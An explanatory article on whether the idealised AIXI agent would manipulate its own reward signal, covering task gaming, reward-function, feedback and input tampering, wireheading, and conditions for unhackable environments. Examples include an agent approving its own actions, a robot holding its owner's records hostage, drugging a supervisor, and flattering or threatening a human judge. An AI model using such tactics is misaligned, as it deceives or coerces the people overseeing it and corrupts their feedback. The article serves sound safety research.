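# Reward hacking by AIXI: whether a universal reinforcement learning agent could manipulate its own reward signal

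## What AIXI is and where its reward comes from

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an artificial agent that learns to act in any environment a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, proposed it in 2000 and set out the full theory in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can do the calculation that selects its actions. Researchers treat it as an upper limit when thinking about real systems. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls it the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour.

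AIXI acts to maximise reward, a number that its designers attach to whatever they want done. This makes it a clean test case for the old worry that such an agent might get the reward without doing the job, for instance by altering the device that delivers it. Whether AIXI would do this depends on how it is defined, above all on where the reward comes from.

### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from numerical feedback. A reinforcement learner isn't shown the right answer, but after it acts, it receives a number, called a reward, that indicates how well it is doing. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot gets +1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies and it has to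 be rescued. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The chapter advises against rewarding the chess program for capturing pieces, because it might then learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

The environment is everything outside the decision-maker. In each cycle the agent sends out an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward number. The part of the input that carries this number is the reward channel. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The agent maximises total reward over time, so it may accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

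Most reinforcement learning methods make simplifying assumptions about the environment, for example that its current state contains everything relevant to the future. Hutter dropped these assumptions for AIXI, whose choices can depend on the entire history and whose environment can follow any computable rule.

### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the agent down in one line:

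$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards; *k* is the current cycle, and *m* is the last cycle that counts. The line is easiest to read from the inside out, starting at the right.

The last sum runs over programs *q*. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment that takes a sequence of actions and prints a sequence of percepts. *U* is a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. The condition under the sum admits only programs that reproduce the history exactly, so AIXI learns by permanently eliminating any program that gets an observation or reward wrong. AIXI can also handle chance in the environment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can imitate any noisy process.

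Infinitely many programs fit any finite history, so AIXI needs a way to weigh them. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are the universal prior, which Hutter took from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964. The prior combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. The weights depend somewhat on the choice of *U*, since an environment that has a short program on one machine may need a longer one on another. The difference in length never exceeds the length of a translator between the two machines, and theorists often ignore it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) caution that it may matter in practice.

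The square bracket adds up the rewards from the current cycle to the last one that counts, and the number of cycles it covers is the horizon. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. A fixed lifetime works if the designers know how long the agent will run, which they usually don't. They can instead discount, multiplying each reward by a factor γ below 1 for every cycle of delay. This sets a time scale of roughly 1/(1−γ) cycles, or about 100 cycles when γ is 0.99.

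Without discounting, an agent with an unlimited horizon can postpone its reward forever. Hutter imagines an agent that earns *s*² days of paid holiday for *s* days of unpaid work. With 110 days to live, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If its life has no end, each further day of work earns more than one extra day of holiday, so the agent keeps working and never takes the holiday.

In the alternating maxima and sums on the left, AIXI maximises over its actions and averages over percepts, which it can't choose. The two alternate because a percept follows each action, and AIXI can take that percept into account when choosing its next action. A chess program searches ahead in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent will make the reply that is worst for it, where AIXI takes a weighted average.

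### A worked example

Suppose only two programs are consistent with the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by their total, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 without changing which action the agent chooses. The agent has two levers and always sees the same observation, so only the rewards differ.

| Program | Weight | Reward for left lever | Reward for right lever |
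|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With a horizon of one cycle, the left lever gives a certain reward of 0.5. The right lever gives an expected reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so AIXI pulls left.

With ten cycles, pulling left every time yields 5. Pulling right once shows which program is correct, and AIXI can choose the remaining nine pulls accordingly. If the 3-bit program is correct, the first pull earns nothing and nine left pulls earn 4.5. If the 5-bit program is correct, ten right pulls earn 10. The expected reward from pulling right first is therefore 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6, which is more than 5, so AIXI pulls right.

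An agent that had to fix all ten pulls in advance would expect 0.2 from each right pull and 0.5 from each left one, so it would never pull the right lever. AIXI tries the right lever because the alternation of maximum and sum lets it choose each later pull after seeing the results of earlier ones. Trying the right lever breaks even at a horizon of four cycles and increases the expected total reward at any longer horizon.

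Suppose the right lever gives a reward of 1. The 3-bit program predicted 0, so it drops out of the sum, and the normalised weight of the 5-bit program rises from 0.2 to 1. Nine more pulls of the right lever now have an expected total reward of 9, so AIXI keeps pulling it. If the lever had given 0, the 5-bit program would have dropped out instead, and AIXI would have returned to the left lever. The formula contains no bonus for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues point out, exploration follows from the calculation whenever AIXI expects the information to increase its total reward, and stops when it no longer does.

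The real AIXI performs this calculation over all the programs that fit its history, not two.

### Where the reward comes from

In AIXI generally, as in the example, the reward is part of the environment program's output. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its action on one tape. The environment reads the action and writes the reward and the observation on the other tape for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. So AIXI receives its reward from outside, on the same tape as its observations, and does not calculate it or check it against anything.

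Hutter's reason for this one-way arrangement is that humans will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong."

AIXI's only goal is reward. The square bracket in the formula contains only rewards, with no term for cans collected, games won, or what the designers intended. AIXI uses observations only as evidence about future rewards, and it values winning at chess only to the extent that winning increases its reward.

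Genewein and colleagues stress that the reward rule is as unknown to AIXI as the rest of the environment, and that AIXI treats every computable combination of the two as a hypothesis. It has to learn about both from its percepts. If AIXI controlled the soda-can robot, one hypothesis would be a program that gives a point for each can in the bin. Another would be a program that gives a point whenever a counter on the bin ticks, whatever made it tick. As long as cans and ticks have always gone together, both programs fit the history and keep some weight.

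Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever, and the action that leads to reward 1 in one environment leads to reward 0 in the other. No agent can do well in both, because it learns which environment it is in only after its first action has fixed all its future rewards. AIXI is therefore optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In a particular environment, some other agent may well do better.

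Sutton and Barto's textbook adds a convention about where to draw the line between agent and environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the circuit that computes a robot's reward in the environment, even when that circuit is inside the robot's body. It reasons that the reward defines the agent's task and so must lie "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The convention is sensible as bookkeeping, but it doesn't stop a physical robot from opening its own casing. It also excludes only arbitrary change, so the agent's actions might still influence the circuit, as they do other parts of the environment.

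### Two ways in which AIXI is an idealisation

Hutter described AIXI's actions as "limit-computable". A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell from the guesses when they have settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this description needs qualifying. No version of AIXI is computable. If one were, some environment could contain a copy of it, predict each action, give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent acts as predicted, and give a reward of 1 forever once it deviates. AIXI would learn to expect zero reward from its own behaviour there. But that environment is also one of AIXI's hypotheses, with a fixed positive weight, and under that hypothesis deviating brings more reward. AIXI would have to deviate from its own choices, which is a contradiction.

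For a fixed lifetime, an action whose value is within any chosen margin of the best is limit-computable. Finding the exact best action is harder because exact ties between actions are difficult to detect. With an infinite horizon and Hutter's original definition of value, even a near-best action can fail to be limit-computable, depending on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter fixed this by revising the definition. Researchers can run only greatly simplified approximations of AIXI, mostly on simple games, so claims about what AIXI itself would do rest on proof and argument.

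The other idealisation is that the agent is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. They repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the rule by which it acts. But a real machine runs on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything around it.

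AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them can contain AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment also falls outside the class of environments AIXI considers. Being unable to represent itself limits what AIXI could work out about its own place in the world, including the last part of the reward channel, where the reward reaches it.

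The break protects the agent's private tape but not whatever produces the reward, which is part of the environment that the agent's actions affect. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. Its reward combines its battery level and the condition of its body parts with reward and punishment from teachers, and its actions move its limbs and drive a loudspeaker. The robot could use its limbs to reach the battery gauge and its loudspeaker to influence the teachers.

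## What counts as reward hacking

If the robot in Hutter's example jammed its battery gauge at full, it would collect the reward for a charged battery while the battery ran down. The observed reward, the number that arrives on the reward channel, would be high even though the true reward, the number the designers would give if they saw the situation as it is, would be low. The true reward is only a standard for judging what the agent did. The agent never receives it, and in most projects nobody works it out.

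Reward hacking means getting high observed reward without the true reward that the designers meant it to stand for. The agent has to exploit the gap between the two. A power surge that pushes the reward gauge to full doesn't count, because it is an accident, and neither does an engineer's recalibration of the gauge, which is a correction. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) separate these cases by what started the change. They first classify reward hacking by whether the agent exploited the reward process as it stood or modified it.

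### Gaming the task

The best-known case of exploiting the process as it stands comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play it. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

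This is task gaming (Everitt and Hutter call it reward gaming), in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward rule without changing the rule or its inputs. The targets were real and the game counted them correctly, but OpenAI wrongly assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

The remedy for task gaming is a better reward rule, though finding one can take several attempts. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an elevator's reward falls with the time people spend waiting, so its best policy is to pick them up promptly and never let them off. Counting travel time as well fixes that, but the elevator may then neglect the upper floors at busy times. Squaring the combined waiting and travel times penalizes long delays disproportionately, and the elevator then behaves sensibly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for learning reward rules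 from people, describes task gaming as solvable in principle by such improvements, but treats whether they will be enough in practice as one of the biggest open questions.

### Tampering with the reward

A better reward rule doesn't help much if the agent can alter whatever applies it. In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that produces the reward, the inputs to that process or the people behind it. Everitt and Hutter describe this as the agent changing its objective to match the world, when it would normally change the world to match its objective. They classify tampering by its target.

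One target of reward hacking is the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each situation. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. At each step, the agent gets +1 for every diamond and −1 for every rock in a goal area. Standing on one particular square changes the value of rocks from −1 to +1. With one diamond and three rocks, the rewards per step are as follows.

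| What the agent does | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brings only the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Brings the diamond and the rocks | −2 | −2 |
| Flips the value of rocks, then brings everything | −2 | 4 |

The agent gets the most reward by flipping the value and filling the goal area with rocks. A real robot has no square that flips the value, but a program on a physical computer calculates its reward, and a sufficiently capable robot might find a way to edit that program.

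An agent can also target the feedback that trains its reward function. Many systems learn their reward function from people's judgements and keep updating it, so a user who notices task gaming can mark it down. The agent may then gain by stopping the user from responding, or by steering the user into approving of bad work. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine an AI that runs a city and learns residents' preferences through a web page. It discovers that it can submit any number of preferences itself, and soon it approves all its own actions, including the submission of these approvals, so the residents' views have little effect.

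Finally, the agent can tamper with the input to the reward function. In a variant of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward depends on a camera's image, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. The pictures move with the agent, so it can walk to the goal area and appear to have delivered diamonds there. The agent also navigates by this camera, so it benefits from memorising the route before covering the lens.

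AIXI treats a reward program, a teacher and a camera alike, as parts of the environment. The classification is for designers, who need to know which part to protect.

### Some hard cases

A useful test for telling gaming from tampering in most cases is whether the same state of the task would earn the same reward before and after the agent's move. A boat that has circled the lagoon a hundred times still gets the usual points for a target, so it is gaming the reward. After the flip on the grid, a rock that used to lose the agent a point earns it one, so the flip is tampering. Some cases need more thought.

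Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button, and the robot puts a brick on the button. The robot is tampering with its reward. The designers meant the trainer's judgement to determine the reward and the button only to transmit it, but with the brick in place the judgement no longer has any effect. One could call this task gaming because the brick satisfies the rule "reward while the button is down", but that rule describes the wiring, not what the designers intended. This tampering replaces the reward function if each press is itself the reward, and supplies false feedback if the presses are used to train a reward function.

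Holding a picture in front of a camera is input tampering, but it is hard to say why, because the camera still works and shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and Hutter therefore look at the relationship between the image and the features of the world that matter to the task. Some variation in that relationship is fine, since a robot must be able to turn its head. Tampering pushes the relationship beyond the range the designers intended, which they seldom write down. Everitt and Hutter also concede that input tampering is a special case of gaming, because a better rule would have checked for fakes.

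That overlap shows in a real experiment, in which an agent was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand so that it looked to human raters as if it were holding the object. Everitt and Hutter list this as input tampering. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a similar case, a claw that should have grabbed a ball, to illustrate a misspecified reward. Input tampering seems the better label, because the raters applied a sound standard to a misleading view.

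Manipulation of a human teacher is harder to classify than manipulation of a camera. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control that responds only to the owner's fingerprint and sends an encrypted signal. Without touching the equipment, the robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward is less than the maximum. Everitt and Hutter treat the threatened owner as a kind of misspecified reward function, because the owner can't give the correct reward in that situation. They class a robot that gives its supervisor a drug to make them approve of everything separately, as influence on the human. Under the definition used here, both are tampering, because the agent acts on the person giving the reward and the reward stops reflecting the quality of the work.

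Flattery can be either gaming or tampering. A teacher who gives marks for compliments has a bad rule, and a pupil who writes compliments is gaming it. If the compliments lead the teacher to mark the same essay more generously, the pupil has tampered with the marker. When a program does the scoring, we can read its code to tell which has happened, but with human judges it will often stay uncertain because there is no code to read.

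Bugs in games are easier to classify as either gaming the task or tampering with the reward function. If a game mistakenly awards points twice for the same coin, a player who keeps collecting such coins is gaming the task, because the scoring rule runs unchanged. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Using it to set the score directly would be tampering with the reward function. Everitt and Hutter label this example "half-real" because the bug exists but the agent exploiting it for reward is hypothetical. The player needs only the ordinary controls to trigger the bug, so confining an agent to a game doesn't by itself rule out tampering.

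### Wireheading and the history of the terms

The older word for tampering is wireheading. The term comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats pressed it compulsively and neglected food and sleep.

AI researchers don't agree on how much the word "wireheading" covers. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a chess-playing agent that modifies its sensors so they always report the maximum reward. Their 2018 report treats a direct change to the reward number as the classic case and also includes changes to the reward function. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a wireheading agent takes control of the keyboard or camera that supplies its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading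 in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists wireheading, in which an agent modifies its own processing of rewards, separately from reward tampering, in which it interferes directly with the reward mechanism. The distinction hardly applies to AIXI, which receives its reward already computed. The term "reward tampering" covers all these cases.

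Until the mid-2010s, most work on the problem was theoretical and concerned idealised agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) connected it with ordinary machine learning. The paper presented reward hacking as one of five practical research problems and called it "a generalization of the wireheading problem". In its running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up might make more messes.

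Amodei and colleagues traced reward hacking to six sources:

- **Partial observation:** The robot has only an imperfect view of the office, so its reward depends on what it sees and not on how clean the office is.
- **Complexity:** Complicated systems have more bugs, and more strategies for exploiting them.
- **Abstract concepts:** A neural network that has learned to recognise an abstract goal may give absurdly high scores to some unusual inputs.
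- **Goodhart's law:** A measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses might pour bleach down the drain.
- **Feedback loops:** A system that shows popular advertisements in larger type brings them more clicks, which make them look more popular still.
- **Environmental embedding:** Something physical has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could interfere with it.

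Amodei and colleagues argued that these causes are general, so reward hacking is not just a series of mistakes by individual designers. They used "wireheading" only for the last cause, which they thought was particularly difficult to prevent. They worried most about cases where a person helps determine the reward, because the agent would then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

Researchers now use "reward hacking" mostly for trained systems, especially language models. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) defines it as exploiting gaps in an evaluation system to get high scores without meeting the objectives behind them, which is broad enough to include tampering. Other papers use the term more narrowly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* limits it to exploiting a misspecified reward, which includes exploiting bugs in the training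 environment. *Detecting Proxy Gaming* treats it as a synonym for specification gaming, another name for task gaming.

Reward hacking also has a formal definition, which compares the true reward function with the proxy that the agent maximises. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if the agent may choose any policy, including policies that act partly at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect proxy therefore leaves some room for hacking.

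### Whether hacking is an error

By its own criterion, which counts only rewards, AIXI neither breaks a rule nor malfunctions when it manipulates its reward signal, though the word "hacking" suggests that it does. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report states that, for any agent that maximises a sum of rewards between 0 and 1, every history in which the reward is always 1 is optimal, whatever the agent corrupted to bring it about. Amodei and colleagues observe that a flaw in the reward function is, from the agent's point of view, "simply how the environment works". *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that wants to maximise reward.

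Reward hacking differs from prediction error. Some systems plan with a learned model of their environment and choose a plan because the model wrongly predicts high reward. When they carry it out, they observe less reward than predicted, so they fail by their own standard. A successful reward hacker receives the high observed reward it predicted.

What has failed is the match between the designers' aim and the signal that was supposed to represent it. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report expresses this as an inequality:

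$$\text{value to the designers}\;\ge\;\text{agent's success at its own goal}\;-\;\text{misalignment}$$

Misalignment here is the expected difference between how the agent and its designers value what happens, measured on a common scale. An agent that hacks its reward perfectly scores very well on its own goal, but the misalignment is so large that the inequality guarantees the designers little or nothing. The inequality gives only a lower limit, so a misaligned agent can still be useful. According to the report, most AI systems of its time were misaligned but useful, because they were too limited to maximize their reward functions to the point where those functions became poor guides.

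The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an experience machine gives people a version of the same choice. The machine would give you the most pleasant delusions you could want, but you would be useless to the real world while plugged in. Many people say they would refuse, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter say that a reinforcement learning agent would enter the machine, while a utility agent, which ranks states of the world by a function of its own instead of adding up rewards, would stay out. In chess, they explain, the utility agent tries to reach a winning position on the board, while the reinforcement learner tries to make its sensors register a win.

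Nozick's machine works by deceiving the person inside, whereas AIXI could choose a similar device without being deceived. It could correctly predict that the device would give it high rewards while nothing else improved, and choose it for that reason. It would have no such reason to choose a machine that only made it believe in rewards it would never receive. Everitt and Hutter make the corresponding point about agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. Such an agent judges each plan by its present beliefs about the future, so it gains nothing from a plan that would only make its later beliefs more optimistic.

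## Environments in which the reward signal cannot be manipulated

AIXI can hack its reward only if the observed reward can differ from the true reward. In some environments, such as a correctly programmed game of tic-tac-toe, the two never differ, whatever actions the agent takes, so an agent that cares only about reward does what its designers want. Defining this class of environments exactly requires a model that keeps the two rewards separate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) provides such a model.

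### A model with two rewards

The model starts from a standard description of an environment: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. To this Everitt and colleagues add two functions. The true reward function Ṙ gives each state *s* a number between 0 and 1, which is the reward the designers intend. The corruption function *C* takes a state and its true reward and returns the number that reaches the agent. The observed reward is therefore

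$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that its reward sensor short-circuits and reports the maximum reward when it stands in the shower. *C* turns every true reward into 1 in the shower state and returns the true reward unchanged in states where the sensor works.

Corruption is worse than noise because an agent can average out the errors of a noisy sensor, which sometimes reads too high and sometimes too low. But the shower gives a reading of 1 every time, so the agent learns nothing by staying longer. The model also doesn't distinguish errors by their cause, so "corruption" covers both task gaming and reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues count the CoastRunners boat as a case of corruption, for example, even though it tampered with nothing.

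An environment is unhackable if *C* leaves the reward unchanged in every state that the agent's actions can bring about from the starting state *s*₀:

$$\hat R(s)=\dot R(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ reachable from } s_0$$

Everitt and colleagues consider the stricter case in which no state is corrupt. Here it is enough that the agent cannot reach any corrupt state, because a state it never enters never adds to its reward. A state must count as reachable even if getting there takes luck as well as the right actions, since a hack that works one time in a thousand may still be worth trying.

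Maximising observed reward in such an environment also maximises true reward. An agent following any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions from the history, passes only through reachable states, and in each of them it receives the true reward. Its total observed reward therefore equals its total true reward in every possible run, so the expected totals are also equal. Since this holds for every policy, a policy that maximises one expected total also maximises the other. The argument works for any horizon.

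The condition is slightly stronger than necessary. If the agent always observed twice the true reward, it would rank all policies in the same order as if it observed the true reward. Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless when the number of cycles is fixed, but not when the agent can end the game early. A bonus of 0.1 per cycle could make it worthwhile for the agent to prolong the game.

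The result guarantees only that any reward AIXI collects in an unhackable environment is true reward. AIXI can still fall into a trap or make poor choices while it learns which environment it is in, and it might even spend time looking for a hack that doesn't exist.

AIXI's environments also don't come with a short list of states, so the state is everything the environment program holds in its memory. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always knows its state and that the corruption in a given state never changes. They left open what happens if the agent can influence the corruption, for instance by building a delusion box, which rewrites its percepts before it receives them. The definition still works in this case if the state includes the condition of the reward mechanism. A robot in the kitchen is then in one state if its sensor is intact and in another if the sensor has been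 rewired, and only the second state is corrupt.

### Why a hack may be unavailable

The most secure design keeps the reward rule out of the state. In a tic-tac-toe program, the state consists of the marks on the board and whose turn it is, while the rule that three in a row earns a point is fixed in the code. Moves change only the state, so no sequence of moves can alter the rule.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, draw this arrangement as a causal diagram. An arrow runs from the agent's action to the state of the world, but none runs directly from the action to the reward, the observation or the rules that produce them. They call such an agent dualistic and count AIXI as dualistic by definition. That seems hasty, because AIXI's formula doesn't limit what an environment program may do with an action. Some programs let an action rewrite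 the reward rule, so whether there is such an arrow from the action to the rule depends on the environment.

A reward mechanism can also be part of the state but out of the agent's reach. If stepping on a blue tile in a grid sets all later rewards to the maximum, walls on every side of the tile make the grid unhackable. This protection is more fragile than in tic-tac-toe, because it holds only if no possible sequence of actions reaches the tile. A gap in the wall or a new action such as digging would defeat it. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* similarly warns that when agents learn their reward function as they go, a small change to the environment can make the learning process manipulable. Designs that seal an agent and its operator in a room aim to give physical systems this kind of protection.

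Finally, an environment may be hackable under the definition, because a corrupt state is reachable, yet give the agent no incentive to use the hack. An agent that maximises observed reward will not use it if every plan that does so has a lower expected total than the best honest plan.

Suppose that honest work earns 0.9 per cycle, while a hack earns 1 per cycle after five cycles of preparation that earn nothing.

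| Horizon in cycles | Total from honest work | Total from the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 35 |
| 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 90 | 95 |

The agent stays honest at 40 cycles and hacks at 100. The reward channel is the same in both rows, so a designer who relies on the hack not increasing total reward has to know the horizon, how much reward the agent gives up to carry out the hack, and how much honest work yields. If honest work already yields the maximum reward in every cycle, a hack can't add any at any horizon, but few real tasks yield that much. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which proposes a different agent, describes AIXI as impossible to direct to arbitrary tasks because it eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking". This claim about tasks in general does not rule out particular tasks in which there is nothing to hijack.

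### Tasks without a body

Many of the tasks for which Hutter first worked out AIXI's behaviour are like tic-tac-toe, in that the agent cannot manipulate its reward signal. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter rewrites several classic problems as environments for AIXI, including sequence prediction, strategic games and function minimisation, none of which requires the agent to have a body.

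Sequence prediction gives the agent the least influence over its environment. The agent guesses the next symbol in a sequence and earns a reward if it is right. The sequence continues in the same way whatever the agent guesses, so each guess affects only the reward for that guess. In function minimisation, the agent chooses inputs, sees the resulting values, and earns more reward for lower ones, but it can't change the function. A game gives the agent more influence because its moves affect the position and the opponent's replies, but they can't change the rule that decides who has won.

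Designers can still choose the wrong reward for such a task. If they only want the lowest value the agent finds by the end of a search, basing its reward on every value along the way is a mistake, because the agent then loses reward whenever it explores. The observed reward would differ from the true one even though the agent cannot alter the reward rule.

A remark by Hutter in the same work helps explain why the reward signal in these tasks cannot be manipulated. He writes that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play chess optimally, but not to drive a car or survive in nature, because those problems are hard even to define properly. Where people can define success exactly, they can write the true reward as a program that delivers it without error. Nobody has a program that defines good driving, so the reward for it has to come from sensors or people's judgement.

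Researchers have run a rough version of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW, on tasks like these. It replaces the two parts of AIXI that no computer can carry out. It replaces the universal prior with context tree weighting, a data compression method that predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent ones. This method averages over all tree-shaped rules that look back up to a fixed number of bits, giving simpler trees more weight. The agent replaces the full calculation over future actions and percepts with a search that uses this model to simulate many possible futures. The search concentrates on actions that have done well so far but still samples the others occasionally, and the agent takes the action with the best average result.

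Hutter reported in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the same agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, by trial and error without being given the rules. Its only outputs were moves in the game, and the game program calculated the score. Its record in these games is therefore no evidence that AIXI would refrain from hacking its reward. An agent inclined to seize its reward channel would have played the same way as one without that tendency, because neither could affect the score except through its moves.

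Hutter's own comments on virtual and physical agents support a similar conclusion, though he made no general claim about hacking. In the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he proposed rewarding a chess or Go agent with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. He said that, given enough computing power, an AIXI-based agent would learn the rules by playing against itself and then play perfectly, and he considered that problem solved. For a household robot, he wanted a person to give the reward as the robot worked. He expected this to go reasonably well while the robot remained below human level but to become critical once it reached that level, and he compared it with children, who respond less well to rewards as they grow older.

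A chess program is safe because it contains no hack for any agent to find. A household robot that is too weak to manipulate its owner is safe only because it can't yet carry out a hack that does exist, and a more capable robot in the same house might manage it. In the same interview, Hutter also said that general intelligence doesn't need a physical body and that training an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world is a promising route, but this was advice about how to make an agent capable. He had written in 2012 that how an embodied AIXI would behave in human society was "essentially unexplored terrain".

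### When a virtual setting is hackable

In a virtual setting, the agent acts only inside a program that computes its reward, but the setting can still be hacked if the program lets the agent's actions change the reward. Majha and colleagues built grids that allow this, 7 to 20 tiles on a side, using the AIXIjs software and a simplified version of AIXI. The agent knew the layout, except for the location of a dispenser that gave a high reward with some fixed probability. It lost a little reward for each move and more for walking into a wall.

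Each grid also contained a blue tile. In one version, stepping on it set every later reward to about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language can safely handle. In another, the tile replaced the reward function so that every location earned the maximum. In the other two, the agent's reward depended on what it saw, and the tile made it see gold all around. The agent used the tile in all four versions. Agents that planned only a short way ahead sometimes failed to use it, while those that planned far enough ahead did so consistently.

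These experiments, which involved no robot, camera or human teacher, show that a reward maximiser will take a hack available inside a program, as the theory predicts. They don't show how readily an agent would find a hack that nobody had put there, since Majha and colleagues supplied the tile and gave it a far larger reward than the dispenser.

#### A game with a scoring bug

If a game mistakenly counts the same coin twice, the state after the second count is corrupt and the game is hackable. Isolating the reward rule would not prevent this, because exploiting the bug is task gaming rather than tampering. Whether the game is hackable also depends on what its designers want. If they are testing an agent's ability to find exploits, they may want the second count, and then the observed reward is the true one.

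The Super Mario bug that lets a player run arbitrary code is more serious. The designers would describe the state of the game as the positions of Mario, his enemies, the coins and so on, but the bug lets a player change the memory that holds the score by moving Mario. To decide whether a program is unhackable, one has to check everything its moves can alter in the machine's memory, including parts that have no role in the game as its designers conceived it. A programmer might be able to check this completely for tic-tac-toe, but doing so for a large commercial game would be daunting.

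#### A simulation with outside connections

Every simulation runs on a physical computer, which also contains the program's memory, other software and perhaps a network card, but this alone doesn't make the simulation hackable. If the agent can only send the machine its choice of one of nine squares on a tic-tac-toe board, and the program handles all nine correctly, the rest of the computer is out of the agent's reach, like the blue tile behind its wall.

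An outside connection can give an agent a way to manipulate its reward signal even in an environment designed to prevent this. An agent that can send messages over a network might reach the computer that stores its score, or a person who can change that score. The people running the agent may not know that the connection exists. They might tell it that it is in a simulation when a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet. Designers therefore have to trace where the agent's outputs go rather than rely on a label such as "simulation".

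#### A game scored by a person

Suppose an agent writes short stories on a screen and a human judge rewards each one with a mark. The agent has no body and can only output text, but a story could flatter the judge, deceive the judge about how it was written, or contain a threat. The judge's mind is part of the environment and the agent's actions can affect it, even though the setting looks virtual from the agent's side.

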